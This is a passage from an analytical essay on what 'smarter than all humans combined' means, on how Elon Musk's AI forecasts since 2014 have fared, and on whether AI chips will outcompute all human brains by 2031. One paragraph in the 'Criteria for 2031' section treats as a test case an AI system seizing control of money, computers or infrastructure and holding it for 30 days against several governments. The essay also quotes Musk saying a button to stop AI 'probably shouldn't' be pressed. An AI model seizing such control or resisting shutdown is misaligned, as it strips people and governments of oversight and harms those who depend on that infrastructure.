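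AI could reach the output threshold through speed or numbers. A million copies of a human-level AI, each working 8,000 times as fast as a person, would do as much thinking per hour as eight billion people. But they might not cross the superset threshold, because copies of one model share its blind spots, while humanity includes people with very different training and experience. A higher-quality AI could cross it with far fewer copies, since some problems may need an idea that no number of ordinary minds would reach.

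Bostrom's collective superintelligence could be made up of humans. Humanity with writing, universities and markets is already far more capable than Stone Age bands were, and a larger and better organised humanity could in principle become superintelligent by his definition. If present humanity counts as a "current cognitive system", a collective superintelligence must vastly exceed it. That is a higher standard than Musk's, which AI could meet by surpassing humanity's combined intelligence only slightly.

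Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed a mathematical definition in 2007. In words, intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In symbols,

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where Υ (upsilon) is the agent's intelligence and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. The agent, π, is a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simple environments count for more. One with a 10-bit program has a weight of about a thousandth, and one with a 20-bit program about a millionth. No procedure can calculate K for every environment, so the definition is a theoretical ideal and not a usable test.

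Under this measure, humanity's intelligence cannot be the sum of individual people's scores. The weights add up to at most 1, and the total reward in any environment is also at most 1, so no agent can score above 1. If an average person scored even 0.001, adding eight billion such scores would give eight million. Humanity therefore has to be scored as one agent, and π then includes everything that affects what humanity does next, including its parliaments, markets, scientific journals, libraries and computers. If humanity were well organised, it would score at least as high as its most intelligent member, since it could always let that person decide, but if it were badly organised, it could score lower than most of its members.

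Treating humanity as one agent is a large assumption, though. The definition gives the agent a single reward to pursue, but people want different things and spend much of their intelligence competing with one another. The definition also ignores speed, one of AI's main advantages, because each environment waits for the agent to act. A committee that deliberates for a year before each action scores the same as an AI that takes the same action in a second. And K depends on the programming language used to write the environments. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a perverse choice of language can make the ranking of agents almost arbitrary.

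### Which side people using AI are on

Both definitions allow humanity to use its machines, which by 2031 will include AI. If people using AI count as humanity, AI can never cross the superset threshold unless it refuses to help, because people could solve any problem it can solve by asking it. A refusal would bring back the contest meaning. The opposite rule, which counts any result produced with AI's help as AI's, is no better, because it would credit AI with a historian's book when AI had only corrected the spelling.

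The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is a hard case because a mathematician guided the AI, but no person could have written the proof by hand. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced it on 20 November 2026. He chose the problem and decided how to continue. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) describes him obtaining the proof by "judicious and patient prompting" of an unreleased model. The model's explanation runs to more than 250,000 pages, which would take one person about 20 years to read at 50 pages per working day. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the people who maintain the Lean proof checker and its library verified the proof.

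A workable rule would give humanity all its institutions, books, laboratories and ordinary software, including proof checkers, but no modern AI models. People could state the task for the AI and supply what it requests, but not steer its reasoning. Work that falls in between, like the Riemann proof, would count for neither side. Humanity without AI no longer exists, so the best available substitute is its record on problems it worked on for decades before AI could help.

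### Mathematics as a test against a whole profession

That record exists in mathematics. In December 2026, the pseudonymous analyst djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That was more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The most in any earlier year was four.

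The 32 include problems resolved by any means, so the figure is an upper limit on what AI did alone. djbinder says the recent problems were solved by "AIs or by humans with heavy AI assistance", and the Riemann proof shows how much the two overlap. At their best earlier pace of four problems a year, mathematicians would have resolved about two in six months without AI, which suggests that AI contributed to about 30. The total doesn't show how many of those AI solved without human guidance.

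Even so, this is the closest thing to a contest between AI and a whole profession. Any mathematician could work on these problems, and solving one would have made their career. In six months, AI and its users resolved them at about 70 times the average rate of the previous 34 years. They did not focus on one easy kind of result, such as finding a single example that refutes a conjecture. Such counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found nearly the same share, 21%, in OpenAI's October release.

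But a list of famous open problems can only show that AI solves problems that people have not solved. The superset meaning requires that AI can solve everything people can. The list would miss AI's failures on problems that mathematicians solve quickly, because those problems never become famous. AI also fails often. OpenAI's model produced results on only 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it was given, or 9%.

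Mathematicians also decide which problems are worth posing and invent the concepts needed to pose them. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, which describes a set of unsolved problems for testing AI, warns that solving all of them would not necessarily make AI superhuman in every aspect of research. The gap between solving problems and doing the whole job is wider outside mathematics, since a drug trial takes years and the effects of a school reform may never be clear. A 70-fold advantage in mathematics, where feedback is fastest and most certain, is therefore a poor guide to other fields.

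### Pooled forecasters against pooled bots

Metaculus's comparison in summer 2026, in which ten professional forecasters narrowly beat the ten best bots, put a human team directly against an AI team. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts, and the score is

100 × ln(b / h)

where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to what actually happened. The bots' average score of −0.26 means that where the professionals gave the true outcome a 60% chance, the bots typically gave it about 59.8%. A year earlier the score was −20, equivalent to 60% against 49%. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of 0.26 or more over 93% of the time, by Wilson's calculation.

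Adding more bots made the AI team worse. All 274 bots together scored −12.08 against the professionals, equivalent to 53% against 60%. The median of a large team moves towards its mediocre members, and the ten best bots have little influence on it. Adding up the intelligence of the world's AI systems poses the same difficulty as adding up the intelligence of people.

Other evidence points to near equality on questions of this type. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with people chosen for their exceptional records. Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by such people, disagrees in *Not So Fast*. It has not found AI equal to them in its work for clients, though it admits that its sample is small. On one question about the US central bank, its forecasters barely reacted to the news and were right, while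 an AI that follows market prices would have moved with the market. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but it is right that short-term questions limit what anyone can conclude.

A tie in forecasting is also weaker evidence of equal intelligence than a tie elsewhere, because some events are close to random. Once both teams have learned what they can from the evidence, neither can do much better, so a far more intelligent forecaster might lead by only a few points.

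Ten professionals also represent only a small part of humanity's forecasting ability, which includes polling firms, statistical offices, intelligence agencies and financial markets. Both teams in the Metaculus contest could read what those institutions publish, so the bots' success rests partly on human work. Skill on standard questions also does not carry over to all others. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that about a year earlier AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how crime would change if a city cut its police budget. Experts he spoke to thought that AI was still behind the top human forecasters on these. Governments need answers to such questions most, and a civilisation that could predict elections but not the effects of its laws would not seem very intelligent.

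### Criteria for 2031

The latest of Musk's five-year dates is July 2031, so the end of that year is a fair deadline. Each meaning of "smarter than all humans combined" needs its own resolution criterion, set well before then.

To measure processing power, the judges would add up the computing speed of all AI chips installed and running on 31 December 2031, then compare the total with the estimated computing speed of one human brain multiplied by the number of living people. They would have to publish the brain estimate now, because the plausible range is so wide that anyone who chose a value afterwards could determine the result.

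To compare output, expert panels in 20 fields, from chemistry to film, would each pick the 100 most valuable new works of 2031 without knowing who or what made them. Investigators would then establish whether people or AI did the central intellectual work. AI would cross the threshold if it did that work for more than half of the selections in at least 16 fields, with shared works counting for neither side. Considering only the best work keeps worthless theorems from counting, and requiring 16 fields means that success in mathematics alone would not be enough. Giving all fields equal weight is arbitrary, as any other weighting would be.

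Testing the superset meaning requires problems that people can solve but whose solutions AI has not seen. The fixed 6 October 2026 edition of ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* is unsuitable, mainly because it contains only problems people have failed to solve, but also because AI models ranked them by importance. Instead, a hundred organisations, such as laboratories, engineering firms and newspapers, could each start a one-year project in 2030 without AI and keep the results secret. AI systems would get the same assignments, budgets and deadlines, with people to carry out physical work on their instructions. AI would cross the threshold if blind judges rated its result at least as good on every project, with a second attempt wherever it lost. Losing the same project twice would refute the claim. Success on every project would only make the claim likely, because a hundred projects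 are a small sample of what humanity can do.

If "smarter" means that AI could win a contest against all of humanity, nobody should test this directly. War games between AI systems and experienced military and security staff would give some evidence, but the organisers would have to decide in advance what the AI controls, and that decision could determine the winner. An actual event would be better evidence. The forecast could count as correct if an AI system takes control of money, computers or infrastructure and keeps it for 30 days while several major governments work together to take it back. If nothing like this happens by the end of 2031, the forecast stays undecided under this definition, because an AI that could win such a contest might have no reason to start one.

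## Musk's AI predictions from 2014 to 2026 and how they have fared

In 2014, Musk was already predicting when AI would become dangerous, and since 2017 he has often predicted when it will outperform people. Several of his predicted dates for AI to surpass any single person have passed, and all of those predictions were wrong. His predicted dates for AI to surpass all of humanity are still in the future.

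### Early forecasts, 2014 to 2023

In November 2014 Musk left a comment on Edge, a website for essays by scientists. It soon disappeared from the site, but *Musk on AGI Timeframes* preserves the text. He wrote that general AI was improving at a nearly exponential pace, and that the risk of something "seriously dangerous" happening was in "the five year timeframe. 10 years at most". The headline in IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years*, mentioned only the five-year period. The ten-year period ended in 2024, but nobody can score the forecast, because Musk did not define "seriously dangerous" and a risk can be real even if nothing happens.

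Musk was more specific in June 2017, when he replied on Twitter to a *New Scientist* article. The article described a survey of more than 350 AI researchers, who saw a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at every task within 45 years, or by about 2060. Musk put the date "closer to 2030 to 2040", arguing that progress was exponential, not linear as the 2060 estimate assumed. Teslarati's *Musk predicts AI will be better than humans at everything in 2030* embeds the tweet, but its headline omits most of the range, as did Fox News.

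In July 2020 Musk told *The New York Times* that AI would be "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years. OrissaPOST's *Artificial Intelligence will beat humans in 5 years, says Elon Musk* (2020) takes this to mean by 2025. Musk added that this did not mean everything would "go to hell" by then, only that things would "get unstable or weird" (also quoted in Fair Observer). AI did not become vastly smarter than humans in that time, though ChatGPT's effect on schools and offices could count as the weirdness he predicted.

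In May 2022, Musk wrote on Twitter that he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. When he launched xAI in July 2023, he expected superintelligence in five or six years. That November, at a *New York Times* conference, he said that AI was less than three years from writing a novel as good as J. K. Rowling's, discovering new physics or inventing new technology. Those three years have just ended. AI has found new algorithms, so he has a good case if one of the three achievements is enough, but the prediction failed if he meant all three, because AI has not yet written such a novel.

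Before 2024, Musk's predicted dates moved earlier, then later. The earliest year he gave for AI to outdo people was 2030 in the 2017 tweet, 2025 in the 2020 interview, and about 2028 when he launched xAI.

### Any single person: from 2025 to 2027

In March 2024, the futurist Ray Kurzweil told a podcast audience that AI would match any person by 2029. Musk replied on X that it would do so by 2025. FOX 35 Orlando's *Elon Musk predicts AI will likely be smarter than 'all humans combined'* reprints the post. In April, Musk gave two slightly different dates in one interview with Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund. Marcus's *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* quotes him as expecting AI smarter than any one person "around the end of next year". HeraldLIVE's *AI will be smarter than smartest human next year, says Tesla’s Musk* (2024) quotes "next year, within two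 years", which would run to April 2026.

The Davos forecast appears in a World Economic Forum transcript. For the months after the trial, *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a post from 31 August, and *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* (Jin, 2026) translates one from September into Russian. The November entry in the table comes from *Welcome to the Singularity* (srmanuel, 2026), an internet forum post.

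| Date and occasion | What Musk predicted | Deadline | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017, Twitter | AI better than people at every task: "closer to 2030 to 2040" | 2030 to 2040 | Open |
| July 2020, *New York Times* interview | "vastly smarter than humans", in under five years | July 2025 | Missed |
| May 2022, Twitter | AGI: "I'd be surprised if we don't have AGI by then" | 2029 | Open |
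| July 2023, launch of xAI | Superintelligence in five or six years (paraphrase) | 2028 or 2029 | Open |
| March 2024, X | "probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| April 2024, Tangen interview | AGI, as "smarter than the smartest human": "next year, within two years" | End of 2025 to April 2026 | Missed |
| October 2024, conference in Riyadh | Anything a person can do, within a year or two (paraphrase) | October 2025 to October 2026 | Missed |
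| December 2024, X | "increasingly likely" to "superset the intelligence of any single human" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| September 2025, public remarks | Smarter than any single person in 2026 (paraphrase) | End of 2026 | Due within weeks |
| January 2026, Davos | "might" happen by the end of the year, and "no later than next year" | End of 2026 to end of 2027 | Open |
| April 2026, testimony | Probably "next year" | 2027 | Open |
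| August 2026, X | "anything digital" at "a superhuman level by the end of next year" | End of 2027 | Open |
| September 2026, X | Better than people in every field by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest (translated) | End of 2027 to end of 2028 | Open |
| November 2026, X | "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived" | None | Musk considers it met |

Musk's court testimony is the best evidence that his predictions for 2025 and early 2026 failed. He testified about three weeks after the "within two years" from his interview with Tangen had expired, and he still expected AI to reach the predicted level the following year. His Riyadh forecast expired in October 2026, when ordinary freelancers could still do most projects in the Remote Labor Index better than AI.

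Musk's announcement that superintelligence has arrived is harder to assess. He made it two days after Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and two months after telling François Chollet, the designer of the ARC puzzles, that AI would surpass people in every field by the end of 2027 or in 2028. If he meant "super intelligence" in its usual sense, he was saying that his forecast had come true more than a year early. But srmanuel reports that on the same day Musk also wrote "Welcome to the singularity" about a claimed 25-fold safety improvement in Tesla's driving software. Safer cars are not an example of the singularity, which is supposed to be the point at which technology improves itself faster than people can follow. He was probably celebrating, and his September forecast to Chollet is a better guide to what he expects.

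In March 2024, Musk expected AI to surpass any single person by the end of 2025. In April 2026, he expected this to happen in 2027. If he meant the end of 2027, his predicted date moved 24 months later over 25.5 months. That is a slippage rate of 0.94, or 0.94 months of delay for each month that passed.

At a rate of 1, the event stays equally far away forever. At a lower rate, the calendar catches up with the forecast after

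(D − T) / (1 − s)

where T is the day of the first forecast and D is the date it gave. For Musk, D − T was 21.6 months. Constant slippage would therefore have AI surpassing any single person 367 months after March 2024, in late 2054.

But that figure depends almost entirely on which statements are included. Musk was still predicting the end of 2027 on 31 August 2026. If the calculation stops at that post, his date moved by the same 24 months in 29.6 months, which lowers the rate to 0.81 months of delay per month elapsed and brings the projected arrival forward to 2033. Using the outer limit in his September post, the end of 2028, raises the rate to 1.19. At that rate the predicted date moves back faster than time passes, so the projection never reaches it.

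Musk's habit of forecasting in calendar years makes this worse. A forecast of "next year" means 2027 throughout 2026, then slips by twelve months if repeated on January 1. The statements also differ in content and confidence. "Every field" includes plumbing and surgery, which "anything digital" excludes, and "might" at Davos is weaker than "probably" in court.

Musk's missed dates are also evidence about his forecasting rather than about AI. Someone who predicts snow for the next day, every day from October, will be wrong for weeks and then right, and the early mistakes have no effect on when it snows. Given Musk's record, his saying "next year" is weak evidence that something will happen next year.

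### All of humanity: from 2029 to 2031

Musk's March 2024 post also gave a date for AI surpassing all of humanity, and he has usually given the two dates together since then. In April he told Tangen that the total "sentient compute" of AI would probably exceed all humans within five years, which Fortune (2024) simplified to AI being smarter than every human on earth. Marcus asked what sentient compute was, and the phrase is still unclear, though it suggests a comparison of processing power.

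Fortune (2026) reports that Musk was "confident" of 2030 on a podcast in early January 2026. *Elon Musk on AI* (2026) provides a transcript of his interview with *The Economist*.

| Date and occasion | What Musk predicted | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024, X | "probably smarter than all humans combined" by 2029 | 2029 |
| April 2024, Tangen interview | "sentient compute" will "probably exceed all humans in 5 years" | April 2029 |
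| October 2024, Riyadh | "probably three years" after AI can do anything one person can | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| December 2024, X | "maybe all humans by 2027/2028", and by 2030 with a probability of "~100%" | 2027 to 2030 |
| September 2025, public remarks | Smarter than all people combined by 2030 (paraphrase) | 2030 |
| Early January 2026, podcast | "confident" that AI will "exceed the intelligence of all humans combined" by 2030 | 2030 |
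| January 2026, Davos | "probably by 2030 or 2031, call it five years from now" | 2030 or 2031 |
| June 2026, X | Four or five years (paraphrase) | Mid-2030 to mid-2031 |
| July 2026, *The Economist* | "Roughly five years is my guess" | July 2031 |

These dates have moved less steadily than his dates for AI surpassing a single person. In December 2024 he moved the date up to 2027 or 2028, though only as a "maybe". He then kept to 2030 for about a year, before changing it to 2031 in the weeks between the podcast and Davos. That last change is so small that he may not have noticed it.

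How fast Musk's forecast has slipped depends on what he meant by "by 2029". If he meant before 2029 begins, the date slipped by about 31 months in the 28 months to July 2026, so the threshold was getting further away. If he meant before 2029 ends, the date slipped by only 19 months, and AI would reach the threshold in 2041 if the forecast kept slipping at that rate. The two interviews avoid this ambiguity because Musk gave five years both to Tangen in April 2024 and to *The Economist* in July 2026. By that comparison, the threshold was still five years away after 27 months of very fast progress in AI.

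Musk's latest forecast gives no date by which it should come true. Radar Digital's *Elon Musk predicts humans will worship AI as a god* reports that, in a podcast of 1 December 2026, he expected digital intelligence to exceed humanity's by several orders of magnitude and said that even trillions of people could not compete. This is a much larger claim than saying AI will narrowly surpass the combined intelligence of eight billion people.

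### Scoring the forecasts

Counting misses treats a cautious guess and a confident promise alike. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, takes confidence into account. For one forecast it is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's score is the average over many forecasts, and lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

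Musk rarely gives probabilities, so scoring his forecasts requires assuming some, such as 70% for "probably" and 40% for "might". His several forecasts for the end of 2025 concern one event and should count once, with a squared error of (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. At Davos he said that AI might become smarter than any single person by the end of 2026. If it does not, that forecast adds 0.16. His forecast for 2027 will add 0.09 if it comes true and 0.49 if it fails.

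If AI surpasses every individual in 2027, Musk will average 0.25 over the three years, no better than someone who said 50% each time. A sceptic who said 10% each time would do slightly worse, at 0.28, because of the large penalty for 2027. If AI has not surpassed every individual by the end of 2027, Musk will average 0.38 and the sceptic 0.01. Three yearly deadlines for the same event are too few to show skill, but the result for 2027 matters more than the misses so far.

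The "~100%" that Musk gave in December 2024 for AI exceeding all humans combined by 2030 is the only probability he has given for either threshold. If it is taken as 99%, his Brier score will be almost exactly 0 if he is right and 0.98 if he is wrong. A forecast of 90% would have scored 0.01 or 0.81. The extra confidence therefore improves his score by 0.01 if he is right and worsens it by 0.17 if he is wrong, so it helps on average only if the true probability is above about 95%. Logarithmic scores, like the one Metaculus used to compare its professionals with bots, punish a failed forecast more harshly, with a penalty of 2.3 at 90%, 4.6 at 99% and infinity at 100%. Musk avoids the infinite penalty only because the "~" allows for a figure below 100%.

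Musk no longer seems almost certain that AI will exceed the sum of human intelligence by the end of 2030. In July 2026 he guessed that this would take roughly five years, until mid-2031, and said only that it "may" happen by then. If mid-2031 is his best guess, he can hardly give it more than an even chance of happening by the end of 2030. A well-calibrated forecaster who is 99% sure should seldom become that much less sure. The average of the probabilities they may hold later has to equal the one they hold now, so a 1% doubt can grow to 50% in at most one case out of fifty. Musk's doubts also grew while AI was advancing faster than most people had expected, which makes the change even stranger. The most likely explanation is that he said "~100%" for emphasis and had not calculated it.

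### The bets Musk did not take

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur who has criticised the AI industry's forecasts for years, has repeatedly offered to bet Musk that his predictions are wrong. The first offer followed Musk's tweet about AGI by 2029. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) recount in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* that Marcus put up $100,000, the technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched it, and other experts brought the pool to $500,000. A foundation offered to host the bet on its website, but Musk did not answer.

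Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had drawn up five tests, and AI had to pass at least three of them by 2029:

1. Watch a film and explain accurately what is going on, including the characters' motives.
2. Read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
3. Work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.
4. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
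5. Turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Only the kitchen test requires a body, so Musk would need three of the other four. AI is well advanced on the last. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI published Lean versions of ten new proofs in the summer of 2026, and Anthropic did the same for VP ≠ VNP. The test requires arbitrary proofs, and these were the companies' own, but the remaining step looks small. Current models also discuss films and novels well, though a strict judge could rule that they don't do so "reliably". Musk ignored the bet, but with more than two years left until 2029, he would probably be the favourite to win it.

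Musk would have lost the bet that Marcus proposed in April 2024. Marcus offered to bet $1 million that no AI would be smarter than the smartest individual people by the end of 2025, and an investor, Damion Hankejh, raised the offer to $10 million. *The Wall Street Journal* asked Musk's staff about it and got no reply. In a follow-up, Marcus reported that 93% of participants in a prediction market expected Musk not to accept. He also pointed out that to win he needed only one intellectual task that the best people could do and AI could not. Some of his candidates, such as riding a mountain bike through a forest and cleaning a house, have little to do with intellect, but he also listed writing Pulitzer-calibre books. At the end of 2025 Marcus concluded that AGI had not arrived, contrary to Musk's prediction.

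Marcus offered to bet another million dollars over the post of 31 August 2026, and Musk again didn't reply. He may have had reasons other than doubt about his forecasts, since a million dollars is a trivial sum for the richest man in the world and accepting would have given a critic publicity. But a bet would have forced him to agree on a criterion for settling it, and he has never stated one.

Marcus did find an opponent in Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on its readiness for AGI. They agreed on ten tasks for the end of 2027. Marcus's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out the terms, which address common sources of dispute. Judges may consult anyone and take months to decide. A task counts as feasible if AI could do it for about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if no company has tried. Musk's forecast for 2027 has the same deadline but none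 of these rules.

Marcus was right that Musk's date was too early, but he underestimated how much AI was about to improve. At the end of 2025 he thought many would agree that building ever larger models had reached diminishing returns, and the proofs of VP ≠ VNP and the Riemann hypothesis followed within a year. In September 2026 he wrote that AI had solved approximately none of the ten tasks, which was already too harsh for one of them, turning published proofs into checkable form.

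### Self-driving cars

Musk has a longer record of forecasts about self-driving cars. In December 2017 he told AI researchers at a conference that fully autonomous driving was two years away with Tesla's new computer, and that within three years it would be "an order of magnitude better than humans". The deadlines were the end of 2019 and the end of 2020. Huddleston (2017) took his remarks from tweets by Stephen Merity, a scientist in the audience.

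At Davos in January 2026, Musk called self-driving "essentially a solved problem". He said Tesla's robotaxis were running in "a few cities" and would be very widespread in the United States by the end of the year. In Europe, he hoped for approval of the supervised version, which requires a driver to watch the road. In 2017 he had predicted that self-driving would take two years, but more than eight years later it was still not quite finished. One product is too little evidence to estimate how late his AI forecast might be, but the same proportional delay would turn five years into at least twenty.

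Fortune's report on the April 2024 forecast lists other delays. Musk had planned to fly to Mars by 2024 but had since moved the date to 2029, and Tesla's Cybertruck came out more than two years late. His companies tend to deliver late rather than never, and some Teslas do carry passengers without a driver.

The comparison with self-driving cars is also somewhat unfair to Musk's AI forecasts. Tesla's cars depended on one company, its choice of cameras and the permission of regulators, whereas any of several laboratories could develop AI that surpasses people, and work such as proving theorems needs no regulatory approval. An AI can also retry a failed proof, while a mistake on a motorway may kill someone. But driving showed that the last few per cent of reliability can take a long time to achieve after an impressive demonstration, and an AI that still lacked them would not be "smarter than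 any human".

### What Musk stands to gain

Marcus thinks Musk's projections miss so often because they raise the price of his shares. The timing is partly consistent with this. In his April 2024 interview, Musk said that training Grok 2, a version of xAI's chatbot, took about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips and that Grok 3 would need 100,000. Anyone who believed his date for superhuman AI had a reason to help pay for the chips. When he spoke in Riyadh that October, xAI was reportedly in talks to raise more money, according to Fortune.

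His stake has since become much larger. SpaceX absorbed xAI in early 2026 and then went public. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* reports that SpaceX's value rose to $2.6 trillion within days but had fallen to $1.6 trillion by late July, a fifth below its price at the first trade. Musk controls more than 80% of the votes. The magazine says his choice to be optimistic about AI "conveniently serves his own interests".

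SpaceX also needs AI to grow because Musk wants to put data centres in orbit. At Davos he said space would be the cheapest place to run AI within two or three years. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* quotes his early-2026 prediction that in five years his rockets will launch more AI computing power every year than the cumulative total on Earth. If AI stalled, few people would need computers in orbit, so the five-year forecast for AI supports the business plan of SpaceX, which he was about to list.

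Still, he has said things that hurt his own company. In the July interview he called Anthropic the current leader in AI, and he told The Economist that Chinese firms had a "good chance" of leading at some point. Someone who only wanted to sell SpaceX shares would have said that Grok was about to win. But the admissions hurt him less than they seem to, because a forecast of very capable AI helps every company in the industry, including those that are behind.

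Musk's early record is the best evidence against a purely commercial explanation for his forecasts. In 2014 he had no AI laboratory to promote, and his forecast was a warning. He has expected fast progress for twelve years, first as a worried outsider, then as a donor to a nonprofit and later as the owner of a competitor. His attitude to the result has changed most. He told *The Economist* that even if there were a button to stop AI, "we probably shouldn't press it".

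A motive makes a forecast less informative, but it can't make the forecast false. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Musk would announce that superhuman AI is near if it were, and an 80% chance that he would announce it if it were not. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that it was near before hearing him should raise that estimate to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. On those assumptions, his opinion barely matters, and any judgment has to rest on other evidence.

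Musk's defenders can also point out that many experts expected AI to progress more slowly than it has. The survey he responded to in 2017, by researchers at Oxford and Yale, gave 2136 as the date for AI taking over all human jobs, according to Fortune (2022). Its nearer dates, some of which Fox News lists, included 2026 for writing school essays, which ChatGPT was doing by the end of 2022. In 2022 Wadhwa and Marcus saw a "giant gap" between the pattern recognition of the time and the AI that Musk imagined, and four years later AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Musk disagreed with the survey because he thought progress was exponential, and that reasoning has held up better than the survey's dates.

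That argument supports his 2017 tweet much more than his forecasts since 2024. If he had kept to the tweet's range of 2030 to 2040, he would not have missed a deadline for AI to surpass people. If AI surpasses every individual in 2030, his 2017 range will have been right, the survey's date 30 years too late, and his 2024 date five years too early.

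## Whether the world's AI chips will outcompute all human brains by 2031

Musk's opinion carries little weight by itself, so his five-year date needs independent support. The easiest way to test it is to compare the total processing power of the world's AI chips with that of all human brains. This comparison uses the most literal meaning of "all humans combined", and it fits Musk's 2024 forecast about "sentient compute". If chip sales keep growing at their present rate and a middle estimate of the brain's computing power is right, the chips will overtake the brains in 2032, about a year later than he expects. But the brain estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, and with today's technology the chips would need more electricity than the world generates.

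### Musk's argument from chips and electricity

Musk has made this argument in pieces, across separate remarks. At the Milken Institute in May 2024, he said that "the percentage of intelligence that is biological grows smaller with each passing month", Nordot reported. He thought biological intelligence could still serve as a "backstop", and he gave no dates.

In 2026 Musk has talked more about how to power the chips. When SpaceX took over xAI in February, he signed a memo arguing that AI depends on data centres on Earth "which require immense amounts of power and cooling", according to Scientific American. He proposes putting data centres in orbit, where they can run on sunlight. SpaceX had already applied on 30 January to launch up to a million satellites for this purpose, according to Astronomy's *Musk sets sights on data center megaconstellation, but is it possible?* (2026). TechRepublic's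 *Elon Musk's SpaceX Merges With xAI in $1.25T Deal* reports that launching a million tons of satellites a year, with 100 kilowatts of computing per ton, would add 100 gigawatts annually. The eventual aim is to launch 1,000 gigawatts a year, according to TechRadar.

As support for the five-year date, these remarks amount to four premises:

1. Processing power measures intelligence, so the intelligence of all AI systems, or of all people, can be added up.
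2. Humanity's total hardly grows.
3. AI's total doubles in less than a year, and chip makers can keep this up.
4. Electricity will not stop the growth, because satellites can use sunlight when power on Earth runs short.

The second premise is safe, since the world's population grows by less than 1% a year and brains stay the same. Whether the third and fourth are enough for AI chips to outcompute all human brains by 2031 depends on how much computing a brain does.

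### How much computing a brain does

Neurons do not do arithmetic, so nobody can count a brain's operations directly. The best-known estimate comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. It estimates how many arithmetic operations per second (FLOP/s) would be enough for a computer to do any task a brain can do, given the right software. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods.

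The mechanistic method starts from the brain's parts. A brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to each other. An average synapse passes on a signal somewhere between once every ten seconds and once a second. Carlsmith assumes that a computer needs between 1 and 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal. Multiplying the three low figures, and then the three high ones, gives

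10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s

10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s

Learning and the brain's slower chemical signals add to this, but Carlsmith doesn't think they add enough to change the range much. The most uncertain factor is the number of operations per signal. If a neuron does complicated processing in its branches before it fires, 100 operations may be too few.

The functional method estimates the brain's computing power by working out how much computing a machine needs to do the job of one part of the nervous system, then scaling up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec used the retina, which detects edges and movement before sending signals to the brain. He estimated that a computer could do the retina's job with a billion instructions per second and that the brain is roughly 100,000 times larger, which gives 10^14 instructions per second for the brain. This assumes that the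 brain uses its tissue about as efficiently as the retina does.

The limit method gives a ceiling based on physics. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules, so a brain running on about 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If each operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more operations per second than that. The fourth method, based on how much information moves around inside the brain, produced no firm figure.

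Carlsmith concluded that, with good software, 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10^21. Calling 10^15 "the brain's processing power" is shorthand, because a better program could lower the figure without any change in the brain.

### The calculation

The research group Epoch AI counts AI chips in H100-equivalents, the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that companies had bought about 20 million of these by the end of 2025. About 4.5 million shipped in the last quarter of that year, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the amount added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, doubling every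 nine months.

At that pace, the four quarters of 2026 add 5.7, 7.1, 9.0 and 11.3 million, bringing the total to about 53 million by the end of December. This fits with Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which reports 2.6-fold growth in computing capacity over one year.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates an H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second, or about 2 × 10^15, with 8-bit numbers, and half that with the more precise 16-bit numbers. Chips in use seldom reach these peak speeds, so 10^15 FLOP/s is a reasonable round figure for actual work. At that speed, the world's AI chips together do 5.3 × 10^22 FLOP/s, while 8.3 billion brains at 10^15 each do 8.3 × 10^24, about 157 times as much.

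The time until the two totals are equal is

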